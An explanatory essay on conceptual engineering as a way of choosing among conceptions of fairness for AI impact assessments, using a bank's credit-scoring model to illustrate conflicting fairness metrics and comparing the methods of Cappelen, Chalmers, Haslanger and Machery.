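# Conceptual engineering as a method for choosing between conceptions of fairness and other contested concepts

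## Why measuring fairness requires choosing a meaning

Conceptual engineering is a branch of philosophy in which people assess concepts and try to improve them or design new ones. Philosophers have long tried to describe what people mean by words such as "knowledge" or "justice". A conceptual engineer also asks whether people ought to mean something else by them, given what they use the words for. People revise concepts outside philosophy too, as when the International Astronomical Union changed the definition of "planet" and legislatures changed the definition of marriage. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) applies the method to choosing what to measure when an organisation assesses the effects of an AI system.

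Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to estimate each loan applicant's chance of repaying, and lends to everyone above a cut-off. An assessor must report whether the system is fair to women and men. The assessor knows who applied, who got a loan and who repaid it, and can estimate how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness that can be calculated from this information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that the philosopher Brian Hedden surveyed eleven of them in 2021. The bank may treat women and men equally by some of these measures and unequally by others. Better data will not resolve the disagreement, because it is about what "fair" should mean.

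### Concept, conception and metric

An impact assessment is a documented examination of how a system or policy affects people, or is likely to. ISO (2025), the international standards body, publishes guidance on such assessments for AI systems as ISO/IEC 42005. The guidance's introduction lists unfair or discriminatory outcomes and environmental harm among the effects that cause concern. From 2 December 2027, some lenders in the European Union will have a legal duty to carry out an assessment of this kind. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, which reproduces the text of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use credit-scoring systems must first identify the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (November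 2026) opens a draft questionnaire for comment. Article 27 names no measure of fairness, so a bank can address every item in it and still have to decide for itself what would count as unfair.

The decision has several layers, and it helps to name each one. A concept, such as fairness, is the general idea that people share when they disagree about what it requires. A conception is one worked-out interpretation of a concept. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls observed that people who disagree about the principles of a just society still each have a conception of justice, and he identified the concept of justice by the role these conceptions share. Rawls took the distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, according to Lister's entry on Hart in a reference work on Rawls. One concept can have many conceptions, although philosophers dispute whether people with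 rival conceptions are always talking about the same thing.

A metric is a computable quantity meant to show how far a system satisfies a conception. In the bank's case, the concept is fairness, and the conception might be that applicants who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The metric could then be the difference between the groups' approval rates among applicants who would repay. A critic can reject this conception without disputing the number, or accept the conception but argue that the number measures it badly.

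### Three metrics

Let D = 1 mean that the bank approves the loan, let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay it, and let G be the applicant's group, either a or b. Then P(D = 1 | G = a) is the share of applicants in group a whom the bank approves. The share is calculated only among applicants who meet the condition after the bar.

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

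P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

Someone who thinks credit is a benefit that groups should share equally has a reason to consider statistical parity. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) thinks this metric is well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require selecting equal proportions of each group, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

Equal error rates, which researchers also call separation, involve two comparisons. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of applicants who would repay and whom the bank approves, out of all who would repay. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank approves, out of all would-be defaulters. Both must match:

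P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

The conception in the background is that people who would behave alike should get like treatment.

Predictive parity holds when the same decision means the same expected outcome in each group. For approvals, this is equality of the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved applicants who repay:

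P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a reason to care about this family of measures. If a score of 80 meant a higher repayment rate among men than among women, anyone using the score would have an incentive to treat men and women with that score differently.

### Why the metrics conflict

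A short calculation shows that in nearly every real case an assessor cannot have all three together, though each seems worth having.

Take a single group and let p be its base rate, the share of its members who would repay. Applicants who would repay and get a loan then make up p × TPR of the whole group. Applicants who would default and get a loan make up (1 − p) × FPR. Everyone whom the bank approves falls under one of these two headings, so the share of approved applicants who repay is

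PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The role of the base rate is easier to see if one divides the approved applicants who repay by the approved applicants who default:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / FPR]

If two groups have equal error rates, the last factor is the same for both, but p / (1 − p) is the same only if their base rates are equal. When the base rates differ, PPV must differ too. It will be lower in the group with the lower repayment rate, because a larger share of that group would default, so more defaulters would get loans at the same FPR. Conversely, if PPV is equal and base rates are not, the groups must differ in TPR, in FPR or in both. Chouldechova drew this conclusion from the same identity, solved for FPR.

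The familiar exception is perfect prediction, which gives both groups an FPR of 0 and a PPV of 1 whatever their base rates. But zero false positives are enough, so a bank that never lent to a defaulter could have equal error rates and equal PPV while still turning away some applicants who would have repaid. If the assessor extends predictive parity to rejections, requiring that rejected applicants in both groups would have repaid at the same rate, perfect prediction is the only exception among systems that do better than chance.

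Demographic parity is also hard to combine with the other criteria. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, which equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). With equal error rates and unequal base rates, approval rates can match only if TPR equals FPR, and then the bank's decisions are unrelated to who repays. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same result, that satisfying both criteria requires selecting at random. Yes-or-no decisions can satisfy both demographic parity and equal PPV, but not if rejected applicants must also be equally likely to repay in each group. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove the general version for scores in *The Pokémon Theorem*. When base rates differ, no informative score can satisfy any two of the three families of criteria unless it predicts perfectly.

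The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A "positive" here is a high-risk label, which counts against the defendant. In 2016 ProPublica journalists found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, answered that high-risk defendants reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings, though predictive parity held approximately, not exactly, at the cut-offs in question. The base rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With those rates, exact predictive parity requires the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate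 to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, regardless of the designers' intentions.

The gaps can be large even when nobody intends them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a score that is accurate in both groups, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent and the same cut-off for everybody. PPV is similar in the two groups, at 73.1 and 68.5 per cent, but the false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 per cent. The score also misses 28.2 per cent of the actual positives in the first group and 52.6 per cent in the second. A lending system with these error rates would deny loans to more than half of the second group's good payers.

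Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conflict does not depend on how the scores are produced, so switching to another algorithm or to a committee of loan officers would not in itself remove it. Their theorem covers three conditions. Calibration requires that among people with a score of 0.7, for example, seven in ten turn out positive in each group. Two balance conditions require that people with the same outcome receive the same average score in each group. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold together only if one of those is nearly true. The bank can equalise error rates by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but it then gives up equal PPV. The conflict would disappear if the groups came to repay at the same rate, but that is a matter for social policy, which somebody assessing one bank's model cannot change.

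### Why a full list of metrics does not settle the matter

One response is to publish all the metrics. Model cards, a standard format for documenting AI systems, partly do this by including accuracy figures for each group and a range of fairness metrics. The full list is very useful because a reader can at least see what the bank has given up. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that studies with a single metric can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see.

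But the bank still has to decide whether the result is acceptable, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out, and to do that it must know which figures matter most in lending. Suppose approval rates are equal but false positive rates are not. A reader who thinks fairness is about access to credit will be content, while one who worries about loans that ruin the borrower will not. In simulations that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite, equal approval rates sometimes left the disadvantaged group worse off, because more of its members took on loans they could not repay. In the COMPAS dispute, too, both sides had sound figures, and publishing them did not end the quarrel. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) attribute the bitterness partly to a lack of clarity about how the disputants were assessing fairness.

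The metrics also usually lack a threshold at which a gap becomes too large. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed measures in AI ethics and found that many lack guidance for setting meaningful thresholds. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate. An assessor who applies this rule to lending has already chosen to judge fairness by selection rates.

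A longer list of criteria would not help either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist can certify that a system is fair. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, then however many of these averages match, another will differ, even when base rates are the same. In the theorem, any statistical difference between groups counts as a possible ground for complaint, but many such differences would trouble nobody. The theorem does not settle how serious the remaining differences are, and deciding which of them matter requires a view about fairness.

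The principle that like cases deserve like treatment does not help much either, though nearly everyone accepts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Two defendants may be alike in how they will behave, which favours equal error rates, or alike in the score they received, which favours predictive parity. The decision's effects on people are a more useful guide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that missed cases may matter most when a test only triggers a second look. When the decision is about detention, a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended. These suggestions are plausible, but each is an argument about what fairness is for in a given setting, and an assessor who relies on one should be able to explain it.

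Some critics go further and deny that any of these statistics has much to do with fairness. Green and Hu, whom the Stanford entry quotes, complain that calling a clash of statistics an "impossibility of fairness" mistakes the map for the territory. The objection is reasonable, and Chouldechova herself stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. But the assessor still has to choose a meaning of fairness, because no one can tell whether a statistic measures fairness badly without some idea of what fairness is.

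### Safety and sustainability

Fairness has the most developed mathematics, but measuring other values also requires choosing a meaning. Safety, for example, covers many kinds of risk. An assessor can count deaths from a disease, but mental safety is far harder to quantify. A report that covers only what is easy to count may leave out what people most wanted to know.

Companies may also be tempted to choose sustainability metrics for their results. Critics accuse companies of "greenwashing" when they perform poorly on the environment but publicise that performance favourably. A review by de Freitas Netto and colleagues, which Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite, finds that much greenwashing consists of selective disclosure. Suppose the bank reports how little electricity its model uses for each loan decision but leaves out the electricity used to train it. The published figure may be correct, but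 readers object because it is not the figure, or not the only one, they care about when they ask whether the system is sustainable. They need some account of what sustainability covers before they can call the omission misleading. A bank that published only its most flattering fairness metric would face the same objection, and to answer it the bank would have to argue for an account of what fairness covers.

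### Justifying a conception before a metric

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose that assessors justify their choice in two steps. In the first, assessors move from the concept to a conception by asking what valuable purpose the concept serves, then choosing the conception that best serves it in their setting. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the main purpose of the concept of fairness is to guide how people deal with one another in a way that promotes social harmony and trust. The best conception may vary with the setting. For example, a court might put consistent procedure first, while a hospital might prioritize equal access to care.

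In the second step, the assessors break the conception down into elements they can measure and compute, check that each belongs in this setting, and justify its weight. If the conception is equitable distribution and the setting is healthcare, for example, access to medical resources probably belongs in the metric and income may not. Assessors will often need several metrics. A firm that filled its vacancies by lottery would achieve demographic parity, yet most people would think the procedure unfair because it ignores merit, so the assessor of a hiring system may need one metric for the distribution of jobs and another for the procedure.

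Conceptual engineering is used in the first step, to choose a conception of fairness. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also count the choice of metric as conceptual engineering, but much of the second step is ordinary measurement, which can be flawless and still rest on the wrong conception. The proposal therefore depends on whether it can be shown that one conception serves the concept's purpose better than its rivals. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect debates about this to remain difficult in practice, and advise assessors in the meantime to be open about which conception they have adopted and why.

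## What conceptual engineering is: Cappelen, Chalmers, Haslanger and Machery

Philosophers who try to improve concepts disagree about what they are improving and what makes one version better than another. Herman Cappelen (a philosopher of language), David Chalmers (best known for his work on consciousness), Sally Haslanger (who writes on gender and race) and Edouard Machery (a philosopher of psychology) give four different answers. The bank's assessor would do different work under each.

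Richard Creath used the term "conceptual engineering" in 1990 to describe the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work, as de Donato-Rodríguez (2025) reports in *Introduction to the special issue New Thoughts on Conceptual Engineering*. Simon Blackburn used it in 1999 in an unrelated way, for what philosophers do whenever they reflect on ideas such as knowledge and freedom. Many writers credit Blackburn with the term, but Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, thinks Creath deserves the credit. Carnap himself occasionally wrote of "linguistic engineering". His procedure, explication, replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose. He judged the replacement by its similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

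Conceptual ethics, the study of which concepts people should use and why, overlaps with conceptual engineering. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett 2020) has both names in its title, partly because Cappelen prefers the first and David Plunkett the second. "Ethics" is meant broadly, so a scientist who asks which concept of species explains most is also doing conceptual ethics. Plunkett compares it to political philosophy, which can help people who want to reform institutions but is worth doing even if nobody reforms anything. Conceptual engineering, as Cappelen uses the term, also includes trying to get a better concept into use. The assessor is doing conceptual ethics when asking which conception of fairness a lender ought to adopt. If the assessor then drafts a new definition and persuades the bank to use it, that work is conceptual engineering.

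### Cappelen: improving what words mean

Cappelen defines conceptual engineering as assessing representational devices, proposing improvements to them and trying to implement those improvements. A representational device is anything people use to represent the world, such as a word or an idea. Cappelen chose this broad term because philosophers disagree about what concepts are and whether they exist. In his own theory, the engineer works on the meanings of words, which Cappelen describes in terms of extension and intension. A word's extension is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is a function that gives its extension in every possible situation.

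Two very similar intensions can differ on whether a word applies to the same real case. Suppose the bank approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, but approves 80 per cent of those who would repay in each group. If "fair" applies only to lenders whose approval rate for women is at least 80 per cent of the rate for men, the bank is unfair, because 45 is 75 per cent of 60. If the threshold is 70 per cent, the bank is fair. It is also fair if the word requires only equal approval rates among people who would repay.

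In their introduction to the volume, Cappelen and Plunkett list several kinds of defect. Cognitive defects make people reason badly, moral or political defects undermine moral or political values, and theoretical defects hinder progress in some field. A semantic defect lies in the meaning, which may be incoherent, incomplete or missing. The word "fair" in a lender's policy could have more than one defect. If the policy doesn't specify which outcomes to compare, the meaning is incomplete. If it requires both equal error rates and predictive parity, which conflict in nearly every real case, staff who reason from the policy will make promises they cannot keep.

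Once the engineer has found a defect, they can live with it, improve the word's meaning, replace the word for certain purposes, or abandon the word. An assessor who followed Cappelen would therefore begin by saying what is wrong with "fair" as the bank uses it. Living with the defect could be sensible if no decision depends on it. Otherwise, the assessor could improve the word by writing a sharper definition into the policy, or replace it in the technical report with "equal approval rates among applicants who would repay" and keep "fair" for the public summary.

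### The master argument

Cappelen thinks the central terms of every inquiry should receive this kind of scrutiny, whether or not anyone has complained about them yet. His reason is what he calls the master argument. He does not claim to have invented it, but in his chapter in Burgess and colleagues he tries to state it in full generality.

The first premise is that any word with a meaning could have had one of many similar meanings instead. Cappelen points to the verb "know", for which philosophers have proposed hundreds of definitions that agree on nearly every case and differ on a few strange ones. The sound of a word doesn't determine which of these meanings it has. Linguists have also documented words shifting to similar meanings over time, so words already in use can take on these alternatives.

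The second premise is that we have no good reason to think a word's current meaning is the best available, and that there will typically be indefinitely many better ones. Words acquire their meanings through a long, messy history that nobody directed. J. L. Austin, in the best-known defence of ordinary language, argued that distinctions which survive for generations must mark something. Cappelen agrees but observes that such distinctions can still be improved, as Austin himself allowed. People's purposes also change, so a distinction that suited an earlier purpose may suit the present one badly.

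The third premise is that when people speak, think and theorise, it is important that their words have the best possible meanings. Cappelen defends this against the objection that no meaning is ever better than another. He finds the objection implausible because the meanings available to people affect what they can think about, which in turn affects how they live. He is willing to weaken the premise, as Plunkett suggests, to require only meanings that are good enough.

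Cappelen concludes that philosophers, whatever their topic, should assess and improve their core terms, and that good meanings for these terms will typically differ from the current ones.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which makes two claims, one better supported than the other. The first, that nobody has shown current meanings to be the best, is hard to deny. It does not imply the second, that better meanings exist, though with so many candidates it would be surprising if none did. Even if they exist, a better meaning may be hard to find or not worth the trouble of switching. Weakening the third premise widens this gap, because a meaning can be good enough without being the best. The argument gives the assessor a reason to examine "fair" but no reason to prefer any particular revision, and Cappelen says plainly that it does not address particular defects or remedies.

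An assessor probably couldn't settle the dispute between the bank and its critics by finding out what "fair" means in ordinary English. Cappelen gives a similar case, in which an all-knowing god announces that the word "torture", as people now use it, does not cover waterboarding. He thinks the debate about waterboarding would carry on, because people also care about what the word should cover.

Cappelen takes seriously the objection that people cannot engineer what they do not control, because he accepts that they have little control over meanings. Externalists hold that what a word means depends partly on facts outside the speaker, such as how people introduced it long ago and how later speakers passed it on. No one can now change those facts, and often no one can discover them. Internalists hold that meaning depends on facts about the individual speaker, but she may have no control over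 those facts or over how they determine what her words mean.

Cappelen replies that most thinking about how things should be is in the same position. People discuss crime in Baltimore and poverty in Bangladesh without expecting to have a predictable effect, and he reports that he could not even influence the speed bumps in his own street. This is a fair defence of conceptual engineering as a subject of study, but it offers little to someone who wants results. Chalmers answers more encouragingly that changing how people use a word is enough for most practical purposes. If everyone applied "marriage" to same-sex couples, it would matter very little if the word's history still tied its meaning to unions of men and women. The assessor is in a better position still, because an assessor can state what "fair" means in one report and use it that way throughout, even though nobody can decree what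 it means in English.

### Abandoning a word

Cappelen's earlier work concentrated on words that could be improved. In *The Concept of Democracy*, Cappelen (2023) takes the most drastic option and argues that people should stop using the words "democracy" and "democratic" in many or most important contexts. He thinks the words are defective in both their history and their current use, that the likeliest explanation of the evidence is that they have no meaning, and that people have easy access to better vocabulary. His argument is about the words, and he takes no side on how countries should govern themselves. He thinks "Is democracy a good form of governance?" is usually a bad question. One might instead ask who should vote on a given matter, and how often.

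Cappelen gives four kinds of reason for abandoning a word. The word may not refer to what its users want it to. It may cause verbal disputes, in which people seem to disagree but are only using the word differently. Using it may have bad consequences, or people may have something better. In *Herman Cappelen The Concept of Democracy*, a review of Cappelen's book, Brennan (2026) recalls an example of how a contested word can be abused. A writer on democratic theory had built controversial commitments into the word "democracy" in a book, then suggested that everyone who cares about democracy already shares them, and so avoided defending them directly. A bank could do the same with "fair" by defining it as whatever its model already achieves.

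Several philosophers would keep the word "democracy". Kazankov, in a doctoral thesis, argues that a mismatch between what a word refers to and what its users want justifies abandoning it only under fairly demanding conditions, and offers a different diagnosis of "democracy" that supports keeping it. *Keep using "democracy" in political theory* (2025) disputes Cappelen's arguments as they apply to that field. Delia Belleri's 2025 reply raises a milder option in its title, *Awareness as an alternative to abandonment?* If people know that a word can mislead, they can keep using it while saying which sense they intend and watching for signs that they are talking past one another. This deals with verbal disputes with less disruption than giving up the word. It would help less if Cappelen is right that "democracy" has no meaning, because there would be no existing senses to distinguish, although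 speakers could still stipulate some.

Cappelen's book considers whether the strategy would also require us to abandon "justice" and "freedom". He offers no general procedure for deciding when a word is too defective to keep. An assessor who gave up "fair" would report approval rates and error rates under their own names, and would avoid Brennan's kind of smuggling. But the assessor would still have to say which gaps the bank ought to close, just as they would if they published every metric.

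### Chalmers: designing new concepts as well as repairing old ones

Chalmers takes the word "engineering" literally. Engineers design, build and evaluate things, and he defines conceptual engineering as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts. An engineer designs a concept by giving a definition, a set of clear examples or an account of the inferences it supports, and implements it by using it and getting others to use it. The engineer then evaluates how well the concept does what people want from it, and may revise the design as a result.

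Cappelen's 2018 book, *Fixing Language*, defined the project as assessing and improving deficient representational devices. Chalmers finds this too narrow, since civil engineers build new bridges as well as repair old ones. He distinguishes re-engineering, which fixes or replaces an existing concept, from de novo engineering, which creates one from scratch. The line is not always sharp. New York built a new Tappan Zee Bridge beside the old one to replace it, and Chalmers would count this as re-engineering because the point was to fix an old crossing.

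One of Chalmers's examples of a concept made from scratch is epistemic injustice, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker developed. It covers wrongs done to people as sources of knowledge, as when a police officer disbelieves a witness out of prejudice. The concept let people recognise a common pattern in many familiar situations, which Chalmers thinks can lead to fairer outcomes. Researchers who devised measures such as predictive parity did something similar on a smaller scale, by identifying a property of scoring systems that ordinary talk of fairness had no precise name for.

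An engineer must also decide which word to attach to a concept. Chalmers calls it homonymous engineering when the old word gets a new meaning and heteronymous engineering when the concept gets a different word. His own best-known case dates from 1998, when he and Andy Clark described Otto, who keeps in a notebook the information that other people keep in memory. They argued that Otto believes what the notebook records, even when he is not looking at it. They could have coined "e-believe" for these extended beliefs and kept the existing meaning of "believe". They used the old word because it is central to how people explain one another's behaviour, and they wanted extended beliefs to be central too. Chalmers adds that he and Clark thought the ordinary word already covered Otto, so he is not sure that they were engineering anything.

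The choice between an old word and a new one matters a great deal to everyone except an ideal reasoner, who could state the same theory with either. People are slow to take up new words, while old ones have prestige and an established role. A legislature that creates "civil unions" for same-sex couples may give them many of the legal rights of marriage, but it cannot give them the associations of the word "marriage". On the other hand, a word with several meanings causes confusion, particularly in theoretical work. Adding a prefix can be a good compromise. The philosopher Ned Block used the term "access consciousness" to distinguish one kind of consciousness from others while keeping the connection to the familiar idea.

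Chalmers thinks most philosophical words have a cluster of related concepts around them, suited to different jobs, and he sees little point in arguing over which is the real one. He proposes giving them separate names, numbered if necessary. An assessor could call equal approval rates fairness-1, equal error rates fairness-2 and predictive parity fairness-3, and then examine what each is good for. Chalmers also holds that in much of philosophy, concepts matter because of the claims people can make with them. With fairness-3, for example, the assessor can say that an approval means the same chance of repayment for a woman as for a man. If nobody needs to know that, the concept may not be worth having, even if it is exact.

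Cappelen objects that the numbered terms depend on the plain one. In his chapter in Burgess and colleagues, he asks what puts a property in the "freedom" cluster and finds no answer except its relation to freedom in the plain, unnumbered sense. He also argues that people who never meet can take part in one long conversation about terrorism or democracy largely because they share a word, so a newcomer who used an invented word would lose contact with that conversation. Chalmers accepts much of this. He grants that words have practical power over people who are not ideal reasoners, and Cappelen acknowledges that Chalmers has never said every new meaning needs a new word.

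Part of the objection still matters for the bank. Separate names would let the assessor describe the system without ambiguity, but the bank can run only one lending policy at a time, and whichever version the public summary calls "fair" will get most of the attention. An assessor who followed Chalmers would name the versions first, work out the role of each, and treat the choice of which one to call "fair" as a separate decision with its own consequences.

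### Haslanger: asking what a concept is for

Haslanger developed her method for gender and race, where what people say about a category often differs from how they treat those they place in it. In *Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?* (2000) and later papers, she distinguishes three ways to take a question such as "What is race?". In a conceptual inquiry, we ask what our concept of race is and answer mainly from people's judgements about cases. In a descriptive inquiry, we ask what kind of thing, if any, people are tracking when they use the word, which usually takes empirical research to answer. In an ameliorative inquiry, we ask what the point of having the concept is and which concept would serve that purpose best.

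She pairs these with three labels for concepts. The manifest concept is the one people take themselves to be applying. The operative concept is the one their practice follows. The target concept is the one they should be using, given their purposes. One of her examples is a school that sends letters to "parents". If asked, the staff might say that a parent is a mother or father, but in practice the letters go to whoever looks after the child, including grandparents and guardians.

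The same division applies to a lender. Suppose a bank states in its published policy that it treats applicants fairly by applying one cut-off to everybody, but its compliance team investigates a branch only when approval rates for women and men differ by more than ten percentage points. A branch that applies the single cut-off and has a gap of fifteen points gets a warning, while a branch that uses two cut-offs and has a gap of three points passes. The bank's manifest concept of fairness is equal treatment by the rule, and its operative concept is similar approval rates. The two can differ without anyone having lied, and managers may be unaware of the difference. To find it, the assessor has to read the files on past investigations as well as the policy.

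Bringing the bank's policy and practice into line would make the bank consistent, but it wouldn't show that the bank had the right standard. To show that, the assessor needs a target concept, and must ask why a lender and its customers need an idea of fair lending. The resulting concept may match the policy, the practice or neither.

Haslanger's best-known example is her definition of "woman". Roughly, a person is a woman if others systematically subordinate her in some respect, such as economically or legally, and mark her out for this treatment because of bodily features that they take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. She defines "man" in the same way, with privilege in place of subordination. Haslanger wanted to give people who fight injustice a concept that picks out what women have in common, without assuming that they all share a psychology or a way of life. She was not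 trying to report what English speakers mean by the word.

Katharine Jenkins objected in *Amelioration and Inclusion* (2016) that Haslanger's definition leaves out some trans women. If the people around a trans woman do not see her as a woman, perhaps because she has not told them or because they refuse to accept it, she may not be marked for subordination in the way Haslanger describes. In that case, the definition does not count her as a woman. Jenkins argues that the definition fails by the method's own standard, because a concept that excludes some women serves feminist purposes badly.

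Haslanger had already faced a related objection, that her definition excludes women who suffer no subordination. She accepted this because she thought the definition should pick out the group that matters for a critique of injustice. The same reply has some force against Jenkins, since a concept of a subordinate social position is useful even if it does not cover everyone who identifies as a woman. But the excluded trans women are often targets of injustice too, so it is harder to say that feminists have no need to pick them out. Jenkins proposes two target concepts, gender as a social class and gender as an identity, and considers both equally necessary. This keeps Haslanger's method but drops the assumption that one concept is enough. Chalmers similarly suggests that an older, biological concept of woman might remain useful in medicine even if it is unjust in social life. Which concept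 the word "woman" should express is still an open question, and for many people it is the most important one.

An assessor can use Jenkins's test by asking whom a proposed conception leaves out. All three metrics of fairness in the bank's case compare people who applied for a loan. The figures omit people who never applied because they expected a refusal, so a bank could score perfectly on any of the metrics even if its reputation deterred one group from applying. If part of the point of fair lending is access to credit, the target concept should probably cover these people too.

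### Machery: studying concepts as psychology

None of the three accounts so far depends on a worked-out theory of what goes on in people's heads when they use a concept. Isaac, in *How To Conceptually Engineer Conceptual Engineering?*, regards this as a serious gap. He complains that Cappelen's framework does not deal with concepts at all, so "conceptual engineering" is a bad name, chosen by people who are supposed to improve concepts. Cappelen admits that he keeps the name because "representational devices engineering" is awkward to say. Isaac thinks that conceptual engineers should learn from psychologists, and Machery has done so more than most.

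In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), Machery first argued for abandoning the idea of a concept. He reviewed decades of experiments on how people classify things and concluded that psychologists had been using the word "concept" for several kinds of mental state. A prototype is a body of information about the typical features of a category, and helps to explain why people recognise robins as birds faster than they do penguins. An exemplar is a memory of a particular member of a category. A theory, in this sense, is a body of causal or general knowledge about a category. In an experiment by Lance Rips, people considered a round object between a US quarter and a pizza in size. They tended to judge it more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza, because they knew that quarters have a fixed size and pizzas do not, so similarity to typical members cannot explain their judgement about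 what the object was.

Machery argued that a person normally has all three kinds of state for the same category and uses them in different mental processes. He thought they have little in common of scientific interest apart from being about the same thing. A good scientific category should support many generalisations about its members, and "concept" supports few. He also thought the word does harm because it encourages researchers to argue over which theory of concepts is correct when each may be correct about a different kind of state. He therefore recommended that psychologists stop using it. Critics such as Daniel Weiskopf replied that a category can be scientifically useful because its members do the same job, even if they are built differently. For Machery, the test is whether the category yields discoveries, which can only be settled by looking at the research.

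The recommendation was about the vocabulary of scientific psychology, and Machery went on using "concept" in philosophy. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) he argues that philosophers should stop using imaginary cases to work out what knowledge or responsibility must be in every possible situation, because people's judgements about such cases are too unreliable. He thinks they should study concepts instead. On his account, a person's concept of something consists of the information about it that comes to mind by default, meaning quickly, automatically and in nearly any context. Most people's concept of a dog probably includes the fact that dogs bark. Many people also know that a dog once flew in a Soviet spacecraft, but this does not come to mind whenever they think about dogs.

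Default information matters because people draw conclusions from it without noticing. Paul Griffiths, Machery and Stefan Linquist tested the ordinary concept of innateness by giving people short descriptions of birdsong. The descriptions varied whether the song was typical of the species, developed the same way regardless of the bird's surroundings, and served a purpose. Each property made people more willing to call the song innate, largely independently of the others. Someone who hears that a trait is innate may therefore assume that it is universal and hard to change, although one does not imply the other. A reformer could respond by giving the three properties separate names or by discouraging use of the word "innate". Andow (2020), in *Fully experimental conceptual engineering*, notes that Machery calls this kind of work "prescriptive conceptual analysis".

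The same kind of study would suit fairness. Researchers could describe imaginary banks that differ in whether approval rates, error rates and predictive value are equal across groups, and ask borrowers how fair each bank is. Because these measures conflict when repayment rates differ between groups, they would have to leave out some combinations or vary the repayment rates as well. The study might show that people who hear "equal approval rates" assume error rates are equal too. An assessor who knew this would avoid calling such a system fair without further explanation.

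Experiments can inform conceptual engineering even though they show how people think, not how they should think. Andow grants that description alone does not settle a normative question, but points out that answering one usually takes a good deal of description. Experiments can reveal what is wrong with a current concept and how people would use a proposed one. Machery likewise holds that researchers can test which of several proposals best meets a standard set in advance, whether the standard is Carnap's or a political goal.

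Andow goes further and argues that experiments can also supply the standards for good concepts. If those standards depend on what some group of people want or are committed to, or if those commitments are at least a reliable sign of the standards, researchers can discover the standards by studying the group. If neither is true, nobody's considered view is any guide to the standards, so neither experimenters nor armchair philosophers could work towards them. He concludes that any project worth attempting could be fully experimental.

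The argument is ingenious, but it doesn't establish which group to study. Borrowers and shareholders may want different things from an idea of fair lending, even after careful thought. Andow responds to people who say they would trust a group only if they already knew the right standards. He argues that if they think they know the standards, they must regard their own minds as a reliable guide to them, and researchers could study those minds. That may be so, but the assessor would then be choosing to rely on one set of people over another, and a survey could inform that choice but not settle it.

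### What changes, and by what standard

The accounts overlap more than their definitions suggest. Cappelen thinks changing the meaning of a word such as "family" might change families themselves, because language seems to help create and sustain social categories, though he admits nobody yet knows how. In *Can conceptual engineering actually promote social justice?*, Podosky therefore reads him as trying to change facts in the world as well as ways of speaking. Podosky places Haslanger among philosophers who want to bring ways of representing the world into line with their functions. He judges this approach the most promising for social justice of the three he considers. The third is Sarah Sawyer's, in which a concept fixes what people are talking about and the engineer corrects their understanding of it.

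The harder disagreement is about standards. Isaac distinguishes philosophers who would judge every concept by one standard, roughly that of scientific rationality, from those who let the standard vary with the concept and its setting. Machery is closest to the first group, although Isaac cites him on the possibility that no single solution is best in every context. The other three tie the standard to people's purposes. An assessor could combine parts of the four accounts, for instance by using Machery's experiments to find the operative concept that Haslanger describes, but would still have to say which purposes matter.

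| | What the engineer changes | What makes the result better |
|---|---|---|
| Cappelen | The extension and intension of a word, and perhaps the social facts that depend on it | Fewer cognitive, moral, theoretical or semantic defects, relative to the purposes at hand |
| Chalmers | The stock of concepts people have, and the words they use for them | How well each concept plays its role, often judged by the claims it lets people make |
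| Haslanger | The concept that guides a social practice, and through it the practice | How well the concept serves the legitimate purposes of having it, including social justice |
| Machery | The information that comes to mind by default when people think about something | Whether the inferences it prompts are sound, and whether it meets goals stated in advance |

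## Checking that rival conceptions answer the same question

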